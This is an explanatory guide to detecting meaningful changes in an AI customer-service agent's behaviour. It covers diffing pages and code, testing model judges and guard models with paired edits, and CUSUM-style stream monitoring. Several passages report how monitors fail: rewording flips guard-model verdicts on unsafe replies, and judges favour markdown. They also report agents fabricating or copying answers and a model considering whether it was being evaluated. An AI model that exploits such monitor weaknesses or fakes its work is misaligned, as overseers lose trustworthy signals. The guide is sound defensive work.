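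A screenshot does not show where a link leads. A "Pay now" button can look unchanged but send the money to a different account, so the shop should also compare the link addresses in the source. *Coral* (2026), which describes changing web pages to blind users, combines several kinds of evidence. Fixed rules discard duplicates and minor style changes but keep any style change that shows or hides part of the page. A language model then judges only the changes the rules could not settle.

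### Policies and terms of service

Open Terms Archive is a free, open-source system that regulators and campaigners use to track companies' terms. According to its *Main concepts*, the system saves a copy of each document, called a snapshot, several times a day. It extracts the terms from the snapshot, removes leftover content such as advertisements and illustrations, and filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. It records a new version only if the remaining text differs from the previous version.

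The text can also differ because the tracker has changed. Suppose a policy has always had sections A, B and C, but the tracker's settings captured only A and B. When a volunteer corrected the settings, section C would look new, and everyone who follows the policy would get a false alarm. Open Terms Archive's *Technical upgrades* explains that the system avoids this by applying the corrected settings to the latest saved snapshot and marking the result as a technical upgrade, which sends no notification. The next regular check starts from this version, so section C appears in both versions being compared. The same procedure covers software updates that change, for example, how the system converts tables to text.

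This works only because the system keeps the original snapshots. The shop should keep its raw observations too, because otherwise any improvement to its monitor would look like a change in whatever it watches.

Documents also move. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 3,463 edits to AI companies' privacy policies, reports that OpenAI had moved its policy to another part of its website. A tracker that keeps requesting the old address may get nothing, whether or not the terms have changed. Open Terms Archive treats a move as a real change in how a company publishes its terms rather than as a technical upgrade. Its *Declarations maintenance* explains that tracking can break because the document becomes unreachable or because the settings stop matching the page. In both cases no new version appears, so a broken tracker looks the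 same as a stable policy to someone waiting for new versions. A monitor should raise a separate alarm when it cannot read its document.

An edit of one word can change what a company owes its customers. This example is made up:

- Before: "We will refund the delivery charge if an item arrives damaged."
- After: "We may refund the delivery charge if an item arrives damaged."

The first sentence obliges the shop to pay, and the second lets it choose. Like the stray "not", this edit would barely change an overall measure of similarity. But it is easy to see in the view described in Open Terms Archive's *navigate history* guide, which shows deleted words in red. For legal text, the monitor should therefore pass on every changed sentence so that a model judge or a person can decide whether a duty has changed. Filters also need caution, because one that removes relative dates such as "updated 3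 days ago" could delete "within 30 days" if it were written too broadly.

### Code

Programmers often change line breaks, comments and names, or move code from one place to another, without changing what a program does. A line-by-line comparison reports all of this. Comparing *syntax trees* removes part of it. A parser, which reads code according to the grammar of its language, turns each instruction into a branching structure. For "refund = price − fee", the top of the tree is an assignment. One branch holds the name "refund", and the other holds a subtraction with its own branches for "price" and "fee". Comments and most spacing do not appear in the tree, so reformatting leaves it the same, while replacing the minus with a plus changes one node. (In Python, indentation determines which lines belong together, so a clean-up that strips leading spaces can change the program.)

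GumTree, an influential algorithm, matches the nodes of the old code's syntax tree with those of the new one and lists what a programmer inserted, deleted, updated or moved. According to *BDiff* (2025), its output is often easier to understand than a line-by-line comparison, but such methods need a parser for every language, and the parsers must be updated as languages change.

Renaming a function still changes the syntax tree. To ignore such edits, a monitor has to detect *refactorings*, edits that reorganise code and are meant to preserve its behaviour. RefDiff, the tool behind *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), reduces a program to its classes and methods and leaves out individual statements. In one example, an AI coding agent renames the method "sum" to "total" and extracts a new method, "add". Comparing names alone would show one method removed and two added, so RefDiff also looks for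 relationships between old and new methods. Another tool, RefactoringMiner, also matches individual statements, using rules. Tools of this kind examine one commit (a saved set of edits) at a time, so they do not detect a refactoring that a programmer spreads over several commits, as *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* (2026) points out.

*RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of filtering out warnings that come only from refactorings. The warnings came from a checker used when two developers change a program separately and then merge their work, which warns if one developer's change might disturb the other's. On 99 merges with known answers, the checker caught 15 of 28 real problems (54%) and raised false alarms on 32 of the 71 harmless merges (45%). With the filter, it caught 14 problems (50%) and raised 22 false alarms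 (31%). On a larger set of merges, the filter discarded 91 warnings, and reviewers agreed with 68 of those decisions. Most of the mistakes involved a changed variable type. In one, a developer had replaced a class from a widely used data library with a class from another library, and the detection tools had labelled this a refactoring.

Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 faulty refactorings made by popular programming tools. In one, the tool moved a method to another class, and the program then printed 20 instead of 10. GPT-5.4 identified 93.8% of the faults on its first attempt. However, 185 of the 226 faults stopped the program from compiling, so an ordinary compiler would catch them. The main test also contained no harmless edits, so it didn't measure the false-alarm rate.

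No monitor can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P that needs no input eventually stops. It would compare two short programs, one that runs P, discards its output and then prints "yes", and one that just prints "yes". These two behave alike exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. A monitor can still be right about many pairs if it may return "don't know" for the rest.

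Running both versions on the same inputs can disprove equivalence with a single different output, but a finite run without differences does not prove that the versions are equivalent (*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, 2026).

A language model can read the edit and look for differences that the tests missed. Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi (2026), in *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 217 edits from an automatic refactoring tool. An expert judged that 64 of them changed the program's behaviour. The model caught 91% of these by majority vote over three answers, with a precision of 67%, which implies about 29 false alarms on the 153 harmless edits, or 19%. GPT-5.2 Thinking caught all 64 but also flagged 133 of the harmless edits.

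The expert considered only the lines in the edit, while GPT-5.2, the stronger model, also considered code elsewhere that might depend on them, including code that nobody had yet written. The model was therefore not simply worse at avoiding false alarms, and Oliveira and colleagues declined to compute an error rate for it. The shop may want this wider definition of behaviour if other companies' programs call its code. Otherwise, the wider definition would give reviewers too many hypothetical problems to check.

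### Camera and satellite images

Passing clouds can change every pixel in a camera image even when nothing in the scene has moved. Seasonal changes can do the same to satellite and aerial photographs. In *Remote Sensing Change Detection via Weak Temporal Supervision*, Bou, Vincent and colleagues (2026) paired aerial photographs of the same places in France taken about three years apart. In roughly 30% of the pairs, the photographs were taken at times of year at least two months apart, enough to alter vegetation and shadows.

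*Semantic change detection* compares what images contain instead of their colours. A network labels each part of an image as building, road, trees and so on, and the monitor looks for changed labels. Bou and colleagues trained their network to ignore shadows and seasons using pairs of photographs of the same place, assuming that nothing important had changed between them. For examples of change, they paired photographs of different places. Some same-place pairs do show important changes, such as a new house, so they removed these in repeated rounds of cleaning. They also compared whole objects instead of single pixels when making the training labels, because a shadow across a roof can distort a pixel comparison.

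*SpotDiff* (2026) outlines each object of the kind the user chooses, averages the similarity of the two images over the pixels inside, and reports a change if the average is below 0.6. When the user asks about buildings, this avoids false alarms from trees that lose their leaves in winter, but it also misses a felled forest. Averaging can hide local damage too. If a fire destroys a tenth of a roof, and similarity falls to 0.2 there but stays at 0.95 elsewhere, the average is still 0.875, well above the threshold for reporting a change.

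Clouds can also hide a forest from ordinary satellite cameras for weeks. Radar penetrates cloud, but its signal varies with the season. *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore uses a statistical test to compare each radar image with earlier ones from a matching orbit. A neural network then checks each suspected loss before the system raises an alarm. *deFOREST* (2025) combines radar with ordinary images. In one test area, ordinary images alone revealed every loss but produced scattered false alarms in intact forest, and adding radar removed many of them.

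Camera movement causes a different problem, because an object can go out of view while staying in the room. *O-SCD++* (2026) notes that methods trained on nearly identical viewpoints perform much worse when the viewpoint changes. *Is It Still There?* (Xie, Li and Meng, 2026) uses 150 pairs of videos that people filmed along different routes and in different light. It also uses control pairs, each made by cutting one video of an unchanged scene into halves that show different parts of it. Qwen3.5, a model that reads images and text, reported changes in 93% of these control pairs when asked what was different.

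The researchers then built a 3D model of each scene from both recordings. They used walls and furniture that had not moved to work out where each object should appear in the other recording, and asked the same model whether the object was still there. False alarms on the controls fell to 12%. After training on such questions, the full system raised false alarms on 7.3% of the controls. It found 60% of the real changes with a precision of 62%, compared with 58% and 34% for an earlier method that relied on geometry and image features. When checking each object, the model could also answer that the place was not in view. A security monitor needs that option too, because it cannot detect a theft if someone has turned the camera to the wall.

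Which changes matter also depends on the viewer. For *StateScribe*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 blind and low-vision people before designing a phone app that announces what has changed since the user's last visit. Of those surveyed, 28 had problems with temporary barriers near building sites, and 19 said they often missed new prices or sale signs. The app compares only the area shown in both the old and new images, so a stapler that was just out of view last time does not count as new. In a test with 291 changes in an office, a mock grocery store and a courtyard, the app caught 84.9% of the changes with a precision of 81.3%. A Gemini model given the same recordings without this filter made 1,558 reports, of which 1,121 were wrong. The app's errors came mainly from distant objects, reflections and cut-off text.

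*Textual Scene Mapper* (2026) describes each scene in words, relative to fixed landmarks, and stores no images, which may suit a home or a hospital ward. Across 20 comparisons, this cut false alarms by 72%, from 255 to about 71, and it found all 10 real changes. Ten changes are too few to show how often it would miss one, and it can only detect changes in details that the first description mentioned.

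| What the monitor watches | Usual cosmetic changes | Representation that removes them | Semantic changes it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Advertisements, timestamps, small layout shifts | Main text, or a screenshot with a trained model | A price inside a picture (text); a new link address (screenshot) |
| Policy or terms | Menus, tracking codes, new tracker settings | Selected text, with saved snapshots for re-extraction | A time limit that a filter deletes |
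| Code | Line breaks, comments, new names, moved code | Syntax tree, minus detected refactorings | A new variable type that a tool labels a refactoring |
| Camera or satellite scene | Light, weather, season, viewpoint | Objects, each compared at its own place | Damage to a small part of an object; anything out of view |

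## Testing a monitor with edits whose effect is known

The shop can find out what its monitor overlooks by editing a real reply in a way whose effect it knows, then checking whether the monitor reacts. The monitor should raise an alarm for a semantic edit but not for a cosmetic one. The shop does not need to know how the monitor works, so it can use the same test for embeddings, entailment checks and model judges.

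The approach comes from *metamorphic testing*, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu described in a 1998 technical report. It suits programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program gives the same answer for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues applied similar tests to language software in a framework called CheckList. As Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) explain in *SANE*, an *invariance test* expects the output to stay the same after an edit, and a *directional test* expects it to change in a particular direction. If the shop's monitor scores how likely a reply is to promise too much, adding a greeting should leave the score unchanged, and changing £40 to £400 should raise it.

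### Making the pairs

The shop first collects replies its agent sent to real customers, because invented replies tend to be tidier. Staff or a language model then makes copies, each with one edit. Suppose a reply reads: "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so we will refund £40 to your card once a manager approves."

| Edit | Result | Should it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Since your purchase was 12 days ago, you'll get £40 back on your card after a manager signs it off." | No |
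| Format | The same words, with the amount in bold | No |
| Order | "Once a manager approves, we will refund £40 to your card, because you bought the kettle 12 days ago." | No |
| Length | The same reply, followed by "Thank you for getting in touch." | No |
| Negation | "will refund" becomes "will not refund" | Yes |
| Number | "£40" becomes "£400" | Yes |
| Recipient | "your card" becomes "your son's card" | Yes |
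| Permission | "once a manager approves" disappears | Yes |

The semantic edits should be as small as possible. If someone adds a "not" and also rewrites the rest of the sentence, the monitor may raise an alarm because of the rewriting, and the testers will wrongly conclude that it detects negation. The cosmetic edits can be larger, since a good score stays the same however many words they change.

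Other researchers' lists of edits are a useful start, but their labels may not fit the monitor being tested. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review of 1,024 papers that produced 191 rules linking an edit to its expected effect. The rule table in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists a change of tense as harmless when a program judges the sentiment of a text. But in the shop's replies, "we refunded £40" and "we will refund £40" make different claims. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests judges by adding a plausible academic-style citation to an answer and treats this as a surface edit, but it would be a semantic edit for anyone monitoring an AI system for invented sources.

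People should therefore confirm every label, reading each pair without knowing which group it came from. Even removing a comma can reverse the meaning, as when "No, refunds are allowed" becomes "No refunds are allowed." *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) alters only spelling and punctuation and assumes, without checking each case, that the original labels still hold.

Edits written by a language model need the most checking. Ludwick and Hsiao had Claude Opus 5 design and write tests for five model judges, which scored texts for qualities such as faithfulness and toxicity. A panel of three GPT-5.2 votes accepted only 57% of the potential test cases. About a fifth of the planned edits did not suit the judge's purpose, and when the plan was sound, the edited text failed to carry it out 29% of the time. The acceptance rate was little better, at 61%, for an older set of hand-written plans that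 Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) published in *Judge Reliability Harness* for the RAND Corporation. When Dev and colleagues used a model to insert rule violations into records of an agent's work, people had to correct 14 of the 16 records, mainly because the model's safety training interfered. They had to correct only 2 of 16 when the model edited records to comply with the rules.

Finally, the shop runs the monitor on every pair and reports how often each kind of edit raised an alarm. It should not merge the cosmetic and semantic results into one accuracy figure. In the RAND test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the 16 records with violations and 15 of the 16 compliant ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 14 and 12. Both were right on 26 of the 32 records, but Opus missed more violations and Gemini raised more false alarms.

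A low number of alarms on cosmetic edits is not enough either, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would score perfectly. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) unintentionally came close to building such a monitor when they trained *guard models*, small models that score whether a chatbot's reply is safe, to give paraphrases the same score. When they trained each model towards the average score of all the paraphrases, the verdicts became very stable, but partly because the models now rated almost everything as safe, and their accuracy on human-labelled replies fell. A more cautious target, which gave more weight to the lower scores when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, made the verdicts more stable and raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on average.

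### How many pairs

If the monitor raises no alarm on any of n cosmetic pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate for such pairs is roughly 3/n. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no alarms, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%.

| Pairs tested, with no errors | Highest true error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

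So a monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 pairs could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If the shop's ordinary replies varied in the same ways as the test pairs, that could mean ten false alarms a day among 980 harmless replies. The same calculation applies to misses. Dev and colleagues used only 10 to 16 items per test, so a judge that got all ten right could still fail on a quarter of similar cases.

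Most monitors make some errors, which widens the range. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 semantic edits, the true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. With 360 of 400, the range narrows to between 87% and 93%. Comparing two monitors takes more pairs than people tend to expect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared ways of prompting a model judge on the same 400 items and could reliably detect only differences of four or five percentage points.

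These figures assume that the pairs are independent. If the shop makes ten cosmetic edits to each of 30 replies, it has 300 pairs, but a monitor that handles one edit of a reply correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as 30 independent pairs, and finding no errors is consistent with an error rate as high as 9.5%. Editing 300 different replies once each is better. The shop also needs enough pairs for each kind of edit, since 300 format changes don't test how the monitor handles paraphrases.

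### The planted answers in the Trust Layer study

A monitor of AI agents often has to judge how an agent got its answer as well as what the answer says. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) audited agents that had completed professional tasks, such as pricing a financial option. One of their checks looks for answers that an agent made up or copied instead of working out. It searches the record of the run for each value in the answer and notes whether it appears in the output of a command, in material the agent read, or only in text the agent typed. A language model votes three times on unclear cases, and the run counts as clean unless a majority of the votes say the answer was made up or copied.

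The researchers first examined the alarms by hand and confirmed all 14 about Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 49 about GPT-5.6 Sol. That is strong evidence about precision, but it doesn't show how many made-up answers raised no alarm. To measure that, the researchers planted the correct answer in runs that the check had cleared. The check flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing supported the planted value, and 2 of the 45 in which executed code had written it.

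The comparison works because the planted value was correct in both groups, and all the runs had looked clean beforehand. The main difference was the value's origin, which is the property the check is supposed to detect. A check that reacted only to a correct answer, or to any sign of tampering, would have flagged both groups at similar rates. The samples are small, so the true rates could be from about 83% to 99% in the first group and from 1% to 15% in the second. The groups also differ in size, so at least seven runs had no partner in the other group.

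Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge that their check misses made-up values that pass through executed code, since a script can print a number that someone typed into it instead of calculating one. If the check is only meant to test whether code wrote the value, the 43 unflagged runs are correct results, and 2 in 45 can be read as a low false-alarm rate. But many of those 43 may be misses if it is meant to test whether the agent worked out its answer.

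The shop can build a cleaner version of this test by pairing the same reply, "I have refunded £40 to your card", with two records of what the agent did. In one record, the payment system accepted the agent's refund command, and in the other it rejected the command. A monitor for false claims should raise an alarm only in the second case.

### Model judges and surface features

Cosmetic pairs are especially important for testing model judges, because these judges respond to features irrelevant to the question they are asked. Language models had this problem before they were used as monitors. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that small changes in a prompt's format, such as different spacing or separators, could greatly change how well a language model did a task.

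Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bold type and lists). An unbiased judge would declare a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing markdown was 76 percentage points higher than its rate of choosing prose. On a subset of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time, so better readability probably explains only a small part of the four judges' preference.

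Length had less consistent effects. When one answer was longer without being better, Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred it, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. The shop therefore has to measure its own judge's length bias instead of borrowing a correction from another judge, particularly as these five models are no longer current.

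The order of the two texts can also matter. In Soumik's test with identical answers, the judges' average preference for either position was at most 0.04. However, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order of two different answers. Both results can be true because a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. These preferences cancel out in an average but not in a count of changed verdicts. A monitor that compares old and new replies should therefore run some pairs in both orders and count the disagreements.

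These biases may be smaller or larger in a monitor, because detecting a change is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. The guard models are a closer match, since they score one reply at a time. One of them gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which classified the second refusal as unsafe. Across six guard models, Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording could reverse the verdict for 36% to 75% of the replies that had first scored as clearly unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those that had scored as clearly safe. A reply counted as reversed if even one of its paraphrases changed the verdict, so the rate for a single paraphrase is lower. The asymmetry is still worrying, because it means that rewording is more likely to change the verdict on harmful content than on harmless content.

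Layout alone can also change a score. Dev and colleagues added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation without changing the words. On all but one of the benchmarks where they tested this, the four judges did worse on average with these edits than with paraphrases or changes in length. A designer might leave such edits out of a test because they seem trivial. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) suggests other edits for testing safety judges, such as adding an apology, because models often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request. The shop could add "I'm sorry for the trouble" to an out-of-policy promise and check whether the monitor still flags it.

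Some of these faults are easy to reduce. The monitor can strip formatting before the judge reads the text, if the formatting does not matter for the monitor's purpose. Soumik also asked judges to score several criteria, reason step by step and assess each pair in both orders. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance. The shop should rerun its pairs after any of these fixes.

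### When the monitor itself has changed

The agent's supplier and the judge's supplier may release updates in the same week. Suppose the shop's monitor raised 67 alarms on 1,000 replies before the updates and 146 on 1,000 afterwards. The increase could come from worse replies, a stricter monitor or both. Yang and colleagues describe this ambiguity for AI evaluations in general.

To separate the causes, the shop keeps the old requests and replies. It sends the same requests to the new agent in the sandbox, then scores both sets of replies with both versions of the monitor.

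| Alarms per 1,000 replies | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 67 | 101 |
| New monitor | 112 | 146 |

The new agent adds 34 alarms in either row, and the new monitor adds 45 in either column. The monitor therefore accounts for more than half of the increase from 67 to 146, and a manager who saw only those two totals would have overestimated how much the agent had changed.

The effects do not always add up. If the new monitor flagged 112 of the old agent's replies but 600 of the new agent's, while the old monitor flagged only 101 of the new agent's, then the new monitor would be reacting to something found only in the new replies, possibly the new greeting. The shop can test this with a paired edit, by adding the greeting to the old replies and scoring them again.

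Because both monitors read the same old replies, the shop can also see which verdicts changed. Suppose the new monitor flags 50 replies that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one flagged. *McNemar's test*, which Yang and colleagues use for such comparisons, counts only the replies on which the versions disagree. If neither version is stricter, the 55 disagreements should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in a billion trials. The test does not show which version is right, so a reviewer has to read the 55 replies to find out.

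A newer judge is not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions in two families of models on four sets of questions. Only 2 of their 18 comparisons showed a reliable improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models, and none of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases did. They also warn that scores can shift because the surrounding software reads a judge's answers differently. In one of their own experiments, the program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. The shop should store the judge's full answers and count the unreadable ones separately.

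The supplier may withdraw the old judge before the shop makes the comparison. If the shop has stored the old scores, it can still fill in three of the four cells. On the agent's old replies, the old judge raised 67 alarms and the new judge raised 112, so the change of judge accounts for 45 of the extra alarms. The new judge raised 146 on the agent's new replies, so the change in the agent accounts for the other 34. The shop loses only the check for an interaction between the two changes. It should also run each judge twice on the same replies, because some verdicts will differ even when nothing has changed.

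### Changes that nobody thought to test

Edits written by a monitor's designers cover only the changes they thought of. In Ludwick and Hsiao's tests of five judges, the standard RAND edits exposed no faults in the judges of professionalism and toxicity, but edits designed for each judge exposed faults in all five. The tailored edits also better predicted performance on real material. When Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as judges of whether summaries were faithful to their sources, the ranking from the tailored edits correlated at 0.85 with a ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the standard edits. The standard set had fewer valid cases (55 against 165) and the comparison covers just one task, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a high pass rate on generic edits is weak evidence that a monitor will catch the changes its owner cares about.

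Single edits are also simpler than real updates. A new model version might change the greeting, shorten every reply and drop one condition from the refund policy, all at once. A monitor that detects the missing condition in an otherwise identical reply may overlook it among the other changes. Once the monitor handles single edits correctly, the shop should test it on replies that combine cosmetic and semantic edits.

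In 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). An agent's answers to test prompts may therefore not resemble its answers to customers.

Reviewers will eventually find real changes that the monitor missed. The shop can turn each one into a new pair by restoring the original wording in a copy of the reply, and then add more pairs of the same kind. It should hide some of the pairs from whoever adjusts the monitor, because a monitor tuned on every pair will score better on those pairs than on the next update.

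## Detecting a change in a stream of scores

Paired edits can show how well a monitor scores single replies, but the scores of an unchanged agent still vary from day to day. The old version of the shop's agent makes an average of about 20 out-of-policy promises a day, but by chance alone it might make 14 on Monday and 27 on Tuesday. The shop needs a rule for deciding when higher counts mean the agent has changed.

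### Why daily tests raise false alarms

The simplest rule compares each day's count with the baseline and raises an alarm if an unchanged agent would produce a count that high on only 5% of days. That is reasonable for a single day, but false alarms accumulate. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives the chance of at least one false alarm over T days as 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance on each day. With p at 5%, that is 51% after two weeks, 79% after a month and 99% after three months. In a year the shop should expect about 18 false alarms from an agent that never changed, and more if it watches several streams.

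A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) calculated how large a drop can be detected by a monitor that averages a language model's accuracy over its last 20 answers in a single conversation. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, one test with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 24 percentage points. If the same 5% has to cover 67 successive tests, the drop must be about 38 points for the same chance of detection.

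Testing each day separately also ignores evidence from earlier days. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so a limit three standard deviations above the average would raise an alarm at 34 promises. Suppose the agent makes 31, 29 and 32 on three successive days. No single day reaches the limit, but the total of 92 is more than four standard deviations above the expected 60. A rule that judges each observation alone is called a Shewhart chart. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) say in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that it loses information by ignoring past observations.

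### Page's cumulative sum

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a method that carries the evidence forward. It is known as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose for now that the shop can label every reply correctly. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose the two rates to tell apart, here 2% before a change and 6% after it.
2. Give each reply X a score ℓ(X) = ln(f₁(X)/f₀(X)), where f₁ is the probability of such a reply after the change and f₀ its probability before. This is the *log-likelihood ratio*. An out-of-policy promise scores ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10, and any other reply scores ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042.
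3. Add the score to a running total, and set the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

In symbols, with W₀ = 0:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with an alarm at the first n for which Wₙ ≥ b

One bad promise adds as much to the running total as 26 harmless replies subtract. At the old rate of about one bad promise in 50 replies, the total usually returns to zero before the next one. At the new rate of about one in 17, it climbs by an average of 0.027 per reply. With a threshold of 4.9, five bad promises would raise an alarm if they came in quick succession, but not if they were spread over a morning.

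The floor at zero prevents old good behaviour from hiding new bad behaviour. Without it, the total would fall by about 0.019 per reply under the old version and reach −566 after a month. If the new version then arrived, the total would take about three weeks to return to zero. With the floor, the total equals the strongest evidence for a change that began at any single point in the past, as Xie and colleagues explain. The last time the total was zero is therefore an estimate of the change point, and the reviewer can start reading there. Between replies, the monitor has to store only the total and the position of its last zero.

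The shop has to choose the 6% in advance, and the choice affects which shifts the method can find. If the true new rate is 4%, the total still climbs, but very slowly. If the rate is below about 3.7%, the total tends to fall, and the monitor may go a long time without an alarm. Xie and colleagues describe two ways to avoid choosing one rate. The monitor can compute the total for every candidate rate and use the largest total, or it can take a weighted average over the rates. Both generally require more computation, because the monitor can no longer update a single number.

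The starting rate may be unknown too. Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, developed a method for streams of yes-or-no observations. After each observation, it splits the record into an earlier and a later part at every possible point and tests whether the later part has a higher rate. In their simulations it performed about as well as a CUSUM that was given both rates. When events are rare, however, it gives fewer false alarms than intended. When they set it to give one every 500 observations, a stream with a 1% rate had one only about every 1,000. The shop's 2% rate is low enough for the same problem, so the shop would get fewer false alarms than it chose and would probably detect real changes later.

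### Average run length and detection delay

The *average run length* is the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For the shop, a run length of 10,000 replies means one false stream alarm every ten days on average. The waits vary widely because they roughly follow an exponential distribution. There is about a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first day, and half the waits are shorter than 6,900 replies.

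The *detection delay* is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. It depends partly on luck, because a total that is already above zero when the change comes has a head start. In 1971 Gary Lorden therefore studied the worst case, which for a CUSUM is a change that arrives when the total is zero. He showed that, as the run length grows, no rule can have a shorter worst-case delay than roughly

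delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change. This quantity, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the information per observation. Every reply adds D to the total on average, and the total must climb to about the logarithm of the run length. The CUSUM attains this limit for long run lengths. A tenfold increase in the run length therefore adds only a fixed number of replies to the delay, while halving the information per reply doubles it.

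For a rise from 2% to 6% and a run length of 10,000, the arithmetic is:

D = 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.02) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) = 0.06592 − 0.03917 = 0.02675

delay ≈ ln(10,000) / 0.02675 = 9.210 / 0.02675 ≈ 344 replies

Now suppose the shop's monitor also reacts to rewording, and wrongly flags a further 8 replies in every 100 both before and after the change. The rates become 10% and 14%. The agent has changed by exactly as much as before, but:

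D = 0.14 × ln(0.14/0.10) + 0.86 × ln(0.86/0.90) = 0.04711 − 0.03910 = 0.00801

delay ≈ 9.210 / 0.00801 ≈ 1,150 replies

The cosmetic flags more than triple the delay, from about eight hours of replies to more than a day. Their rate never changes, but they make each flag weaker evidence of a bad promise. The shop's item monitor, with a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, has much the same problem. It would flag 6.7% of replies before the change and 10.1% after, for a delay of about 1,140 replies.

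Lorden's formula holds in the limit of long run lengths, and at a run length of 10,000 it overstates the delay. A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees a run length of at least 10,000, but in this example the true run length would be several hundred thousand. The shop could lower the threshold to about 4.9 and still have only one false alarm every 10,000 replies.

| What raises a flag | Rates before and after | Information per reply | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay with the threshold tuned to a run length of 10,000 |
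|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-policy promises only | 2% and 6% | 0.0267 | 344 | about 160 |
| Out-of-policy promises and rewording | 10% and 14% | 0.0080 | 1,150 | about 420 |

The formula is therefore more useful for comparing scores than for predicting a delay. Tuning the threshold shortens both delays, but the monitor that reacts to rewording is still more than two and a half times slower.

A CUSUM also detects the shift sooner than counting promises in blocks of 100. It takes about 250 replies, compared with 400 for the rule that raises an alarm at 8 promises in a block, and gives no more false alarms.

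### The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic

The CUSUM uses only the most likely starting point for a change. A related method, named after Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts, adds up the evidence for all possible starting points. Its statistic begins at R₀ = 0 and follows the recursion

Rₙ = (1 + Rₙ₋₁) × f₁(Xₙ)/f₀(Xₙ)

The 1 accounts for the possibility that the change begins with the current reply. In the refund example, a bad promise multiplies the quantity in brackets by 3, and a harmless reply multiplies it by 0.959. After a long run of harmless replies, the statistic settles near 23.5 instead of zero, because many recent replies each remain slightly plausible as the start of the change.

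The two statistics are on different scales, and *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) warns that they need quite different thresholds for the same false-alarm rate. The usual threshold for guaranteeing a run length of 10,000 is 10,000 for Shiryaev-Roberts and 9.21 for the CUSUM.

According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given run length. Shiryaev proved, for a continuous version of the problem, that his procedure has the shortest average delay when the change comes long after monitoring begins, following many false alarms and restarts. A refund agent that runs for months between updates is closer to Shiryaev's case. For long run lengths, though, both methods reach the delay in Lorden's formula,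 so the shop has more to gain from removing cosmetic flags than from switching methods.

### Detecting the start of a hallucination

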